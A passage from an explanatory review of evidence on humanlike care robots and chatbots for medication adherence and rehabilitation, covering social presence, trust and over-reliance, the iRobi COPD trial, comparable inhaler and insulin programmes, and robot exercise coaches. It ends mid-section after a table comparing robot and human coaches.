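# How Humanlike to Make AI for Care, Medication Adherence and Rehabilitation

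## What makes a care machine humanlike, and why it might matter

Humanlike care machines are robots and computer programs that look, sound or behave somewhat like a person and that remind people to take medicine, coach them through exercises or keep them company. Some are socially assistive robots, which help through talk, gesture or company rather than through physical force, such as lifting a patient out of bed. Others are conversational agents, which are programs that converse in text or speech, with or without an animated figure on a screen. In *Embodied Intelligence Applications in Health Care Populations*, Shu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 83 studies of health care systems with a physical or virtual body. Humanoid robots and humanoid figures on screens accounted for 32 studies each, and animal robots for 13. Older adults were the most common users, in 45 studies.

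When a pill is due, a pillbox can beep, a tablet computer can show a line of text, or a robot can speak the reminder aloud. The University of Auckland's *Robots helped patients with drug and exercise routines* (2018) describes one such talking robot, the iRobi, which researchers put in the homes of lung patients. A doll built to act as a grandchild can say, "Grandma, it's time for your medicine." All four machines give the user the same information. The argument for the robot or the doll is that people may be readier to act on a request that seems to come from somebody. The worry is that, for the same reason, they may also believe the machine more, or grow fonder of it, than a pill timer warrants.

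### Features a designer can change one at a time

Humanlikeness is the degree to which a machine looks, sounds or behaves like a person. It is made up of separate features, such as a face, a warm voice, a body and memory, and a designer can include some without the others.

| Feature | Plain version of the reminder | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Text on a phone | A robot standing in the kitchen |
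| Face | The word "Reminder" on a screen | A face that blinks and moves its lips |
| Movement | None | Turning and nodding when the user speaks |
| Voice | A tone | Warm, conversational speech |
| Name and role | "Medication timer" | A first name, or a place in the family |
| Relational talk | "Take one pill now." | "Well done, Mary, five days in a row!" |
| Memory | Every reminder starts afresh | "Is your knee better than on Tuesday?" |
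| Claims to feelings | None | "I was worried when you missed your pill." |

Relational talk means praise, use of the person's name, humour, empathy and references to past sessions, added to the task instructions. It often draws on memory, though a system can store a user's history and never mention it.

Wording alone can make a machine seem much more humanlike. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes first-person pronouns, self-naming, expressions of emotion and outputs such as "I think I am human at my core". *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) identifies 17 humanlike behaviours in AI replies, and one of its examples of self-referential language opens with "As an AI language model, I". A sentence can therefore contain a humanlike cue even as it discloses that the speaker is an AI. Relationship-seeking AI invites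 a personal bond through simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

All of this is anthropomorphic design, the designer's choice of humanlike features. Anthropomorphism is the user's tendency to treat a thing as a person, and it arises easily. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics for about four minutes. The model's instructions barred it from pretending to be human, but almost 68 per cent of participants still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5 per cent the speed of response. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness or a soul.

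In a second experiment, with 2,400 people, the same team varied the design. One bundle of features covered presentation and included a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times. The other covered sociability and included warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Each bundle alone raised the humanlike rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised it by 0.39. That combined effect was smaller than the 0.69-point gap between the average ratings of two groups of countries in the first experiment, where the design did not change.

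Age matters too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Differences in Interactions with a Conversational Agent* (2020), a 14-day study in a real-life setting, older adults said things like "I love you" to a voice assistant that younger adults treated as a tool. *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting* (2022) found that older and middle-aged people compared a robot with human attributes more than younger people did. But in the ten-country experiment, humanlike ratings rose with age and then fell, peaking at around fifty according to the published coefficients. The results may differ partly because participants in the experiment typed for four minutes, while those in the 2020 study had a voice assistant at home for two weeks.

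### Presence, adherence, trust and attachment

Social presence is the user's sense of being with another social being while using a machine. A widow who says good morning to her reminder robot, and feels slightly rude when she forgets, is experiencing it. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) covers 233 findings from 152 studies of virtual reality and other media, and reports that behaviour raised presence more consistently than looks. On-screen figures that nod at the right moment or meet the user's gaze usually raise presence. Photographic realism gives mixed results. In one experiment, a more realistic face raised presence when the eyes moved realistically and lowered it when they did not. Touch feedback raised presence in nine out of ten studies, although most of those tasks involved handling an object together, which favours touch.

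Adherence is the extent to which a person takes medicine or does exercises as agreed with a clinician. Someone who agreed to fourteen doses a week and took twelve has mostly adhered.

Trust is an attitude that can lead to the act of reliance, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance does not always reflect trust, because people also rely on systems to save time or effort. A man who believes that his robot knows his prescriptions trusts it. He may also take whatever pill it names because the label is too small to read, in which case he relies on the robot whether or not he trusts it. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), add that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully, and few patients could check how a talking robot produces its sentences.

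Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task at hand. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe this as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. For example, a user with calibrated trust relies on the robot for reminders but calls the pharmacist about drug interactions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the typical test, in which researchers make a system more or less trustworthy and see whether users' reliance changes to match. Experiments on humanlikeness instead change the system's face or manner and leave its reliability alone, so any extra trust has a cause other than reliability. The extra trust isn't necessarily bad, since it may by luck bring a user who trusted a good reminder system too little closer to the right level.

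Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, such as taking a second dose because a faulty robot repeated its reminder. It also means depending on the system for something it cannot do, such as judging whether a chest pain can wait. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs over-reliance with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice, such as ignoring a correct reminder.

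Attachment is an emotional bond with the machine. People show it by seeking the machine out and becoming distressed when it is taken away, like a resident who asks for the robot every morning and grieves when it goes for repair. Saying "I love you" to a voice assistant is weaker evidence of attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish emotional dependence from accepting wrong answers, and regard it as an open question whether the first leads to the second.

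### Computers as social actors

The idea that machines can prompt social behaviour goes back to the 1990s, when Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their co-workers argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while denying that computers deserve such treatment. This claim is known as "computers are social actors". *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen health agents, cites the typical findings that people prefer a computer that flatters them and cooperate more with one on their own colour-coded team.

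The best-known experiment dates from 1994. A computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to be kinder when an interviewer asks about himself, and the students treated the computer similarly. Those who answered on the same machine rated it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 among those who used the other machine. Each group had ten students.

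To compare such results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. The result is a standardised effect size, often written *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 1994 figures convert to a *d* of about 1.6, which is very large. But an estimate from twenty people is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.6.

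Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people. Both groups gave an average of 5.7 (*d* = −0.03). The group sizes imply a confidence interval from about −0.37 to 0.31, which excludes an effect close to the original but not a small one. Heyselaar suspects that novelty drove the 1994 result, and cites robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching faded after three weeks. Another possibility is that people now assume all computers share data, and so were polite on both machines. If novelty is the explanation, the benefit of a humanlike machine may fade long before treatment ends, since patients take some pills for decades.

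A desktop that calls itself "this computer" is also a poor stand-in for current systems. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments typically used single sessions with fixed-rule machines, while current AI adapts to a user and keeps a history, so social responses to it could develop differently. Research cited in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) gives an early sign that these responses may weaken, as people's politeness to AI declines during an interaction, and faster than it does between humans.

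### From a humanlike feature to better health

The argument for humanlike care machines is that a humanlike feature raises social presence, which makes people feel more motivated or accountable, and that this feeling changes their behaviour and so improves their health.

The middle of the chain comes largely from *Supportive Accountability* (Mohr, Cuijpers and Lehman, 2011). Accountability is a person's expectation that they may have to justify what they did or failed to do. Mohr and colleagues argue that it keeps people using an online health programme when they see their coach as trustworthy, benevolent and expert, and when the coach asks about actions more than results. In the pill example, "Did you take it this morning?" should work better than "Why is your blood pressure still high?"

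Their coach, however, is human. They state that accountability requires the presence of another human being and report that human support raises adherence considerably more than automated reminders do. Anyone who applies the model to a robot is extrapolating, but designers have done so. *The Effects of Social Presence on Adherence-Focused Guidance in Problematic Cannabis Users* (2018) describes a planned trial of an online self-help tool with a mostly automated coach called Deborah, whose friendly face and short videos are meant to imitate a counsellor.

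The link is hard to detect even when the coach is human. In *Does Brief Telephone Support Improve Engagement With a Web-Based Weight Management Intervention?* (2014), coaching based on the model did not detectably raise participants' sense of accountability. Many participants dropped out, so the trial may have missed a modest effect. Participants without a coach also felt fairly accountable, perhaps because the website already had a human tone.

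Accountability can backfire. Mohr and colleagues warn that people who experience monitoring as control may do less of what the coach wants, and that a target such as three log-ins a week can lead people to log in but do little else. They define adherence as use of the online programme, which is not the same as following the treatment. A patient can chat with a robot every day without taking their pills, and taking pills on time will not help if the prescription is wrong.

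Social presence can also do harm. If it makes patients trust a machine more without making the machine more accurate, they may rely on it too much. If it eases their loneliness, they may grow attached to the robot and be hurt when the project ends and it is taken away. Some people also want less presence. Oh and colleagues point out that socially anxious people tend to prefer plainer media, and conjecture that the same is true of people who feel vulnerable. A patient may find it easier to admit a missed dose by ticking a box than by telling a machine with a face.

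### Why "robot versus usual care" is the wrong test

Suppose a trial gives half its patients a robot and the other half usual care, meaning whatever they would have received anyway, and the robot group takes more of its pills. That group also received extra reminders, clearer instructions, technician visits, attention from researchers and the novelty of a new gadget. A pillbox with an alarm might have worked as well. Assigning patients to groups at random makes the groups alike at the start, apart from luck, so a later difference must come from what each group received. It doesn't show which part of the care caused the difference. The 22 randomised trials in the review by Shu and colleagues had generally favourable results, but this problem limits what anyone can conclude from them about humanlikeness.

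The remedy is an active comparator, a control condition that gives the same help without the feature under test. Mann, MacDonald and colleagues (2015) partly did this in *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions*. Either a robot or a tablet gave sixty-five people health questions, simple physical tests and a relaxation exercise. Those with the robot talked and smiled more, were more likely to do the exercise and reported more trust. The health task was the same, so reminders and information cannot explain the difference. But the robot differed from the tablet in its body, the way it presented itself and its novelty, and the study cannot separate their effects.

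*Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) varied only what a robot showed on its screen. The robot took the blood pressure of thirty students and staff three times, displaying a humanlike face, a silver face or the words "healthcare robot" in random order. People liked the humanlike face best and attributed the most mind to it. They liked the silver face even less than no face, so making a robot more humanlike is not always an improvement. Blood pressure did not differ between the three displays. A few minutes in a laboratory could hardly have improved anyone's health, but the result does show that a display can greatly change how people see a robot without changing their blood pressure readings.

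In the 2,400-person chatbot experiment, users of the most humanlike version wrote more messages than users of the plainest one, with a *d* of 0.25. This means the average user of the most humanlike version wrote more messages than about 60 per cent of users of the plainest. But in a game where users could entrust points to the chatbot, the difference was 0.002, and the data ruled out even a small effect of 0.2. These averages may hide opposite reactions, since some humanlike designs raised self-reported trust in Brazil and lowered it in Japan, though Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They also caution that their users typed about everyday subjects such as food, and that the results for trust may differ when someone wants medical advice or when the machine has a voice and a body.

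## A reminder robot for patients with lung disease

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD, restricts airflow in the lungs and usually gets worse with time. Most patients need a preventer inhaler every day, even when they feel fine. But adherence is only around 50 per cent, and poor adherence makes a hospital stay more likely. *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* (Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a talking robot could help.

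The 60 patients, from South Auckland in New Zealand, had just been in hospital with COPD. They were about 70 years old on average, and almost nine in ten had severe or very severe disease. The researchers randomly assigned half to have an iRobi robot at home for four months on top of standard care, and half to standard care alone. Both groups received inhalers with a sensor that logged each use, so the main adherence figures do not depend on patients' memory or honesty.

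### What the robot did

The iRobi has a touchscreen, a voice and a head that turns to follow people. When a dose was due, it reminded the patient and recorded whether they took it. At least twice a week it reminded them to do their rehabilitation exercises and played videos of another patient doing them. Once a week it measured heart rate, blood oxygen and breathing, and asked about symptoms. Patients could also watch short lessons about COPD and see charts of their health and adherence.

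When a patient pressed the "I am feeling unwell" button, the robot asked whether it was an emergency. If so, it told them to dial 111, New Zealand's emergency number. If not, it asked whether the problem was related to their COPD. If it was, a new set of readings was taken and a physiotherapist received a text message. Otherwise, the robot advised the patient to contact their family doctor.

Two part-time physiotherapists checked the data every working day. The software alerted them when a reading was out of range, or when a patient missed more than three doses or exercise sessions in a row. For example, if a patient who used an inhaler morning and evening stopped on Monday morning, the software would send an alert after Tuesday evening's missed dose, and a physiotherapist would phone on Wednesday to ask what was wrong. One patient's record showed more than 30 uses of a reliever inhaler,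 the kind for sudden breathlessness, within a few minutes. The physiotherapist phoned the patient and consulted a clinician, and the patient's medication was changed as a result. Nobody monitored the data at night or at weekends, and staff told patients to seek help in the usual way at those times.

### More puffs, but no fewer hospital stays

Patients with a robot took 48.5 per cent of their prescribed preventer puffs, while the control group took 29.5 per cent (P = .03). For a prescription of four puffs a day, that is about two puffs instead of just over one. The P value means that a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a hundred if the robot and everything that came with it made no difference. Broadbent and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 0.68, but their means and standard deviations give a value closer to 0.57.

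The result is fragile. By chance, the robot group began with more additional illnesses and more past hospital admissions than the control group. When the researchers adjusted for this, the P value rose to .07, just above the conventional limit of .05. The gap grew slightly, to 20.5 percentage points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about −2 to 43 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to very large. Preventer records also covered only 19 of the 30 patients in the robot group, compared with 26 of the 30 controls. If the missing patients were the less careful ones, the robot group's average looks better than it should.

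Patients with a robot reported doing their exercises about 2.5 more times a week than at the start, while controls reported two fewer. That difference was clearer statistically (P = .001), but it is based on self-reports from people who knew somebody was monitoring their exercise.

The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, days in hospital for breathing problems. The robot group spent 50 days in hospital and the control group 65 (P = .90), with 15 admissions in each group. Quality of life did not differ significantly either. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a very large effect (*d* = 1.15), which they later called optimistic. Even with a robot, the average patient missed half of the preventer medicine, which limits how much their lungs could improve.

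Half of the robots developed technical faults, including lost network connections, dead touchscreens and failed hard disks. The physiotherapists spent 62 hours troubleshooting. The faults also made patients think worse of the robots, so a more reliable machine might have done better.

### A friend called Bob, or a police officer

The researchers interviewed 25 patients when collecting the robots. Nineteen had found theirs useful. All nineteen mentioned the reminders, and fifteen said that the robot had a personality and was good company. Many had given it a name. One patient named it after a great-grandson who had moved overseas. Another called it Bob, patted it on the head and often caught himself talking to it. A third said, "I will have no friend at home anymore!" These responses show strong social presence, and the last remark suggests attachment as well. Because the interviews took place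 at collection, they don't show whether patients missed the robot afterwards.

The other six did not enjoy having it, and three of them sent it back early. All six found it a nuisance to manage, and five said they already coped well with their medicines and exercise. Three found it unnerving. One said, "I felt like I was being policed because people were monitoring", and felt guilty about it. Another disliked how the robot's head followed them around and hoped there was no camera inside. The turning head, which usually makes a machine seem more attentive, seemed like surveillance to this patient. One patient also complained that the robot told them to take medicines they had already taken. A patient who relied too heavily on the robot could take a double dose as a result.

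Ahmad, Fuentes Toro and colleagues heard similar worries when they interviewed ten older adults and held workshops with eighteen caregivers for *Exploring the Potential of Social Robots in Supporting Home Medication Management*. All the caregivers were positive about medication robots and wanted them to track doses and alert somebody when the patient missed one. Only two of the older adults felt positive about how a robot would affect their independence, and one of the ten compared it to having CCTV running all day. These participants had only watched a video of a reminder robot, but the paper also describes an earlier study by Broadbent's team in care homes, where 15 of 29 participants found real reminder robots useful and the rest had little interest in them.

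The trial did not test whether patients who befriended the robot were more likely to take their medicine. Broadbent and colleagues did find that patients who used the robot's medication function more often also took more of their inhaler doses (a correlation of 0.82), but a conscientious person is likely to do both. Over the four months, patients used the medication function 464 times on average, compared with 29 times for entertainment. Patients who disliked the robot tended to have better adherence at the start, so they did not need to be fond of it to take their medicine.

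### What else came with the robot

Besides the robot's company, patients got its reminders, charts, lessons and check-ups. Physiotherapists also phoned them and spent 49 hours on medical issues found through the monitoring, all for the robot group. This was nearly two hours for each of the 27 robots delivered. The controls had a sensor on their inhalers, but the study gave them no reminders and no calls when they missed doses.

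Any of these could have raised adherence. The calls are an especially good candidate because they make patients accountable to a person. A patient who skips four doses has to explain it to a physiotherapist. The patient who felt policed was also complaining about the people behind the robot.

The trial had no active comparator, such as a tablet with the same reminders, charts and calls, so its results don't show what the robot's face, voice or company added. Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the robot's social side may have worked together with the reminders and instructions, and they call for a comparison with a tablet.

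### Inhaler programmes without a character

Programmes that offer similar help without a social character are another benchmark for the robot. *Digital remote maintenance inhaler adherence interventions in COPD* (Aung, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies with 1,432 patients. Together, two randomised trials showed that a full programme of reminders, feedback and contact with health staff raised adherence by 17.8 percentage points compared with a sensor alone (confidence interval 9.1 to 26.5).

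One of the two trials is the robot trial itself, so only the other is useful as a benchmark for the robot. In that trial, Criner and colleagues (2021) gave half of 138 patients an inhaler device that reminded them before doses and after missed ones, and the study team contacted those who overused their inhalers. Over six months, these patients used their inhalers correctly on 77.6 per cent of days, against 60.2 per cent for patients with only a sensor.

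*Effectiveness of a Multicomponent Digital Therapeutic Program on Inhaled Medication Adherence* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison from Beijing, in which 158 patients had a sensor attached to their inhalers. For 106 of them, the sensor buzzed when a dose was due, an app displayed their adherence, and clinicians could see the data and contact them. The other 52 had a silent sensor and usual care. Over 24 weeks, adherence was 59.5 per cent in the first group and 33.1 per cent in the second (P = .009).

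| Trial | Help given besides a sensor | With help | Sensor only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues | Talking robot, charts, calls from physiotherapists | 48.5% | 29.5% | 19.0 points |
| Criner and colleagues, reported by Aung and colleagues | Reminders, contact from the study team about overuse | 77.6% | 60.2% | 17.4 points |
| Wu and colleagues | Buzzer, app, follow-up by clinicians | 59.5% | 33.1% | 26.4 points |

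These gaps are not strictly comparable. Criner's figures are based on days of correct use and the others on puffs, and Wu's patients were younger and mostly less ill than Broadbent's. The estimate for the robot is also so imprecise that it could hide a real advantage. Still, the robot's gap doesn't stand out from the others, which suggests that a friendly robot doesn't add a great deal to reminders and phone calls.

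Adherence in the Beijing trial fell over time. In the first four weeks it was 85 per cent with the programme and 77 per cent without it, and in the last twelve weeks it was 43 and 12 per cent. The buzzer and the calls slowed the decline but did not stop it. Broadbent and colleagues report one average for all four months, so their results don't show whether the robot's effect was fading in the same way. Patients in Beijing also largely ignored the parts of the app that required their input, and filled in the daily symptom diary only 7 per cent of the time. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from help that required no effort, such as the buzzer.

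Better adherence did not clearly improve health in these programmes either. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in flare-ups, lung function or quality of life. Gregoriano, Dieterle and colleagues (2019), in *Does a tailored intervention to promote adherence in patients*, tested a service similar to the robot's, but without a robot. Their 75 treated patients, who had asthma or COPD, got a daily alarm and a support call when they missed medication or doubled their use of rescue inhalers. They did not go significantly longer before their first flare-up than the 74 patients in usual care. They had 39 per cent fewer flare-ups overall, but that difference could also be due to chance (P = .07). The robot's failure to reduce hospital stays is therefore fairly typical of adherence programmes for lung disease, and is weak evidence about robots in particular.

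Simple devices also seem to break down less often. In the studies that Aung and colleagues pooled, 14 per cent of participants had trouble with lost or faulty devices or apps, while half of the iRobis had faults.

### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

A machine can also support adherence by making the treatment work better. Many people with type 2 diabetes who start insulin need frequent dose changes but may see a clinician only every three to six months. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) programmed an Amazon smart speaker to adjust the dose between visits.

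Each day the patient said, "Alexa, check in with clinical trial." The smart speaker asked about recent insulin use and that morning's blood sugar, then told the patient how much insulin to take. The conversation lasted about two minutes. The speaker followed fixed rules from medical guidelines, and the patient's own clinician had set the starting dose and the target range. If blood sugar stayed too high, the speaker raised the dose by a set amount, and if it fell too low, the speaker lowered the dose.

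The trial had 32 patients and lasted eight weeks. Patients with the assistant took 82.9 per cent of their insulin doses, compared with 50.2 per cent in standard care, a difference of 32.7 percentage points (confidence interval 8.0 to 57.4). Half of them reached the right dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of those in standard care reached it by the end of the trial. By then, 13 of 16 patients with the assistant had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of 16 in standard care.

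The assistant had a human-sounding voice and a name but no face or body, and Nayak and colleagues designed the conversation to be short and simple rather than friendly. The control group also had a smart speaker, which reminded them every day to fill in an online log, so having a talking speaker at home cannot explain the difference. The controls lacked the daily conversation and the new doses that came out of it. Patients with the assistant had an average of 7.3 dose changes, compared with 1.6 for the controls. Seeing the treatment work gives patients a good reason to continue with it.

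The adherence figure is weaker than it looks because it relies on patients' own logs. Someone in the control group who took insulin every evening but forgot to log it would be counted as missing those doses. Telling a speaker about a dose is easier than filling in a form, so part of the 33-point gap may reflect better record-keeping. The researchers also did not test the same dosing rules in an app without a voice. The blood sugar results are harder to dismiss, although patients mostly reported those themselves too.

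People will also take dosing advice from software with no social character. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 33 people with type 1 diabetes used two dose calculators in turn. They accepted 93.5 per cent of the mealtime doses from a plain calculator, but 78.7 per cent of those from an AI system that adapted to each patient. The AI system did not control blood sugar any better, so the patients' caution seems reasonable.

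### A ward robot and medication chatbots

The clearest recent test of a humanlike robot with hospital patients took place in Maribor, Slovenia. In *A randomized pilot study evaluating socially assistive robot effects on patient engagement*, Mlakar, Smrke and colleagues (2025) assigned 229 surgery patients to either standard care or standard care plus Frida, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. Frida greeted patients, went through the admission questionnaire with them, explained wound care and demonstrated exercises. Nurses, doctors and physiotherapists had approved all of its lines, and a researcher supervised every session.

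Frida had no detectable effect on either main outcome. Patients' engagement in their own care hardly changed in either group, perhaps because it began at 4.3 on a five-point scale and had little room to rise. Ratings of the quality of care fell by about the same amount in both groups. Pain improved more in the robot group (P = .043), but this was one of seven comparisons on quality of life. Seven independent comparisons would have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Doctors treating the robot group could also use a new decision-support tool on their ward rounds, so even a real effect on pain might not be due to Frida.

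Of the 118 patients assigned to the robot, 23 dropped out before completing the first questionnaire, while none of the 111 controls did. If those who left least wanted a robot, the remaining patients should have been more open to it than the full group. In an exploratory analysis, engagement did improve relative to the controls among patients who had welcomed the idea of hospital robots beforehand. Mlakar and colleagues did not measure whether patients took their medicine, so their trial cannot confirm or contradict the result from New Zealand.

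Most newer research on medication concerns chatbots. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.69 on the same scale as *d*, about what Broadbent and colleagues reported for the robot. But the result depends heavily on how researchers measured adherence. The effect was 1.14 in trials that relied on patients' own reports and 1.05 in trials that counted pills. In the two trials that used pharmacy refill records, it was only 0.13 and not statistically significant.

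Daily contact also seemed to work better than occasional messages, but the two trials with daily contact were also the two that counted pills, so the method of measurement could explain the difference. One of these two, from Pakistan, tested a WhatsApp chatbot that came with access to a doctor at any hour. All six trials compared a chatbot with standard care, so they have the same problem as the robot trial. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Medication Management for Older Adults* (2026) also reports consistent gains, but it groups smart pill dispensers, spoken reminders and personalised prompts together, so it does not help separate the effect of a humanlike voice from that of a useful alarm.

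Most of the chatbots in the review by Chen and colleagues, which covers studies published up to August 2025, appear to have followed scripts. Chatbots built on large language models can converse much more freely, but they are only beginning to reach trials of this kind. Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, randomly assigned patients with weak bones to such a chatbot or to traditional education. They wanted to see whether it could teach people to manage their condition, rather than whether it could get them to take their tablets.

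The largest chatbot trial has a design that could separate the chatbot's effect from that of the reminder. *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence* describes four groups: usual care, a plain text reminder, a more persuasive text, and the persuasive text plus a chatbot. Patients received messages when they were at least a week late collecting a refill. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the chatbot's effect. The review by Chen and colleagues instead compares the chatbot group with usual care, so its estimate includes any effect of the texts. Among 4,640 patients, those in the chatbot group had medicine available on 63.0 per cent of days over a year, against 60.6 per cent in usual care. The adjusted gain was 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 4.2, and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected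 for multiple comparisons. The chatbot's own effect is probably smaller than this, unless the texts lowered adherence.

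## Robot exercise coaches: friendly talk, a physical body and the human alternative

Exercise is a good setting for testing humanlike features one at a time. A session lasts long enough for a coach to chat, praise and demonstrate, and a camera can count every arm raise. The New Zealand lung patients said they exercised more often with a robot at home, but nobody measured whether they did. Researchers who build robot exercise coaches have the equipment to measure this, and a few have changed only the coach's manner or body while keeping the exercises the same. But most of them have compared how much people liked each coach, and few have compared how much people exercised.

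### Praise, names and jokes

*Socially Assistive Robot Exercise Coach* (Fasola and Matarić, 2013) describes a robot that leads older people through seated arm exercises. It has a humanoid torso on a wheeled base and a face that changes expression. The robot raises its arms into a pose and asks the user to copy it. A camera tracks the user's arms, and the robot corrects mistakes with instructions such as "Raise your left arm and lower your right arm." In other games, the user repeats a sequence of poses, memorises an ever longer one, or makes poses for the robot to copy.

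Fasola and Matarić wanted to increase intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. To test whether relational talk helps, they recruited 13 people aged 77 to 92, 12 of them women, through senior living communities in Southern California. Each person exercised for ten minutes with a relational version of the robot and ten minutes with a plain one, and about half used the relational version first. The relational version praised every correct pose, reassured people after mistakes, used their names, joked and referred back to what they had done together. The plain version only demonstrated the poses, corrected errors and reported scores.

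Most participants preferred the relational robot. Eleven of the 13 rated it more enjoyable, and ten rated it higher as a companion and as an exercise coach. All three differences were statistically significant. Ten also rated it more useful, but that difference was not significant. When asked to choose between the two robots, eleven said that the relational robot was better at motivating exercise and that they would pick it in future. Ten said the plain robot was more boring. One participant said of the relational robot, "It's nice to hear your name, it's personal."

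However, social presence hardly differed between the two versions. Both scored high, and only seven of the 13 participants rated the relational one higher. Friendly talk made the robot more likeable but did not detectably increase the social presence that is supposed to motivate people. A moving robot with a face may already feel like company, so jokes may add little. A sample of 13 is also too small to reveal a small difference.

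The study does not show that friendly talk made anyone exercise more. All the measures came from questionnaires, and the people who judged the relational robot "better at motivating" had spent only ten minutes with it. Fasola and Matarić reasonably treat enjoyment as a sign of intrinsic motivation, but a person can enjoy one session and still skip the next. Users could also learn from praise such as "Great job!" that their pose was right, whereas they had to work that out themselves when the plain robot silently moved on. Some of the frustration with the plain robot may have come from this missing feedback. A third version that just said "correct" would have helped separate the effect of feedback from that of friendliness.

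### The same robot in the room or on a screen

In a larger study, Fasola and Matarić compared the physical robot with a computer simulation of it on a flat screen. Thirty-three people aged 68 to 88 each did five 20-minute sessions over two weeks. Sixteen spent the first four with the physical robot and 17 with the simulation, and everyone switched for the fifth. The main comparison used ratings from the fourth session, when some of the novelty should have worn off.

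| Average rating out of 10 | Physical robot | On-screen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Useful | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Helpful | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Social presence | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Companion | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Exercise partner | 7.2 | 5.8 |

The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two fell just short of significance. The difference in enjoyment was large (*d* of about 0.8), but with so few people the confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5. After meeting both robots, 27 of the 33 preferred to exercise with the physical one. Thirty-three younger adults who did the same five sessions gave broadly similar answers.

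When participants switched coaches in the fifth session, those who moved from the screen to the physical robot rated the robot higher, as expected. Those who moved from the robot to the screen rated the screen version only slightly lower for enjoyment (6.9, compared with 7.5 for the robot), though their ratings of social presence clearly fell. Fasola and Matarić suspect that opinions of the physical robot carried over to its on-screen copy. If they are right, a clinic might need the expensive physical robot only for the first few sessions, though they didn't test this.

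Across all 33 people's 20-minute sessions with the physical robot, the system also logged an average of about 108 completed exercises and one break per session, with no failed poses in the main game. These figures show that the robot can lead a brisk session, but they include no matching figures for the screen. Because nobody failed a pose in the main game with the robot, a physical body could hardly have reduced failures there anyway.

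Other research suggests that a robot's physical body affects what people do. Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues (2022), in *Personalised socially assistive robot for cardiac rehabilitation*, describe a study by Kidd and Breazeal in which 45 people who wanted to lose weight or keep it off used a robot, a tablet or a paper log at home. Over the six weeks, those with the robot kept using it for longer than the others used the tablet or paper log. This result concerns adherence to record-keeping rather than to exercise.

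*Social Buddy or Exercise Coach?*, by Hata, Hu and colleagues, reports a 2022 result from Salomons and co-workers in which people coached by a physical robot did 69 per cent of their exercises correctly, compared with 57 per cent for those coached on a tablet. Unlike the ratings, this result measures how well people exercised, but it doesn't show why the body helped. An arm position is easier to judge on a solid figure than on a small flat screen, so the robot may have helped by demonstrating the exercises more clearly rather than by being better company.

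### Human coaches at five care centres

A robot coach may also replace or assist a human coach. Čaić, Avelino and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic Versus Human Coaches for Active Aging*, compared robot and human coaches in a study of 58 clients of five elderly care institutions, aged 79 on average. All of them played a game projected on the floor, for about eight minutes on average. They stepped sideways or moved their arms to steer a paddle and hit a ball.

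A woman coached 22 people, and Vizzy, a 1.3-metre wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body and a female voice, coached 36. Both coaches invited people to play, led them to the game, explained it and encouraged them, using the same sentences. Vizzy was only partly automatic. Operators in the same room, whom the researchers introduced as technicians, listened through its microphone and chose its lines. Their judgement should have narrowed the gap between the two coaches.

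| Average rating | Human coach | Robot coach |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth of the coach (out of 5) | 4.82 | 4.45 |
| Competence of the coach (out of 5) | 4.84 | 4.50 |
| Enjoyment of the game (out of 7) | 6.83 | 6.50 |
| Usefulness of the game for health (out of 7) | 6.40 | 5.56 |

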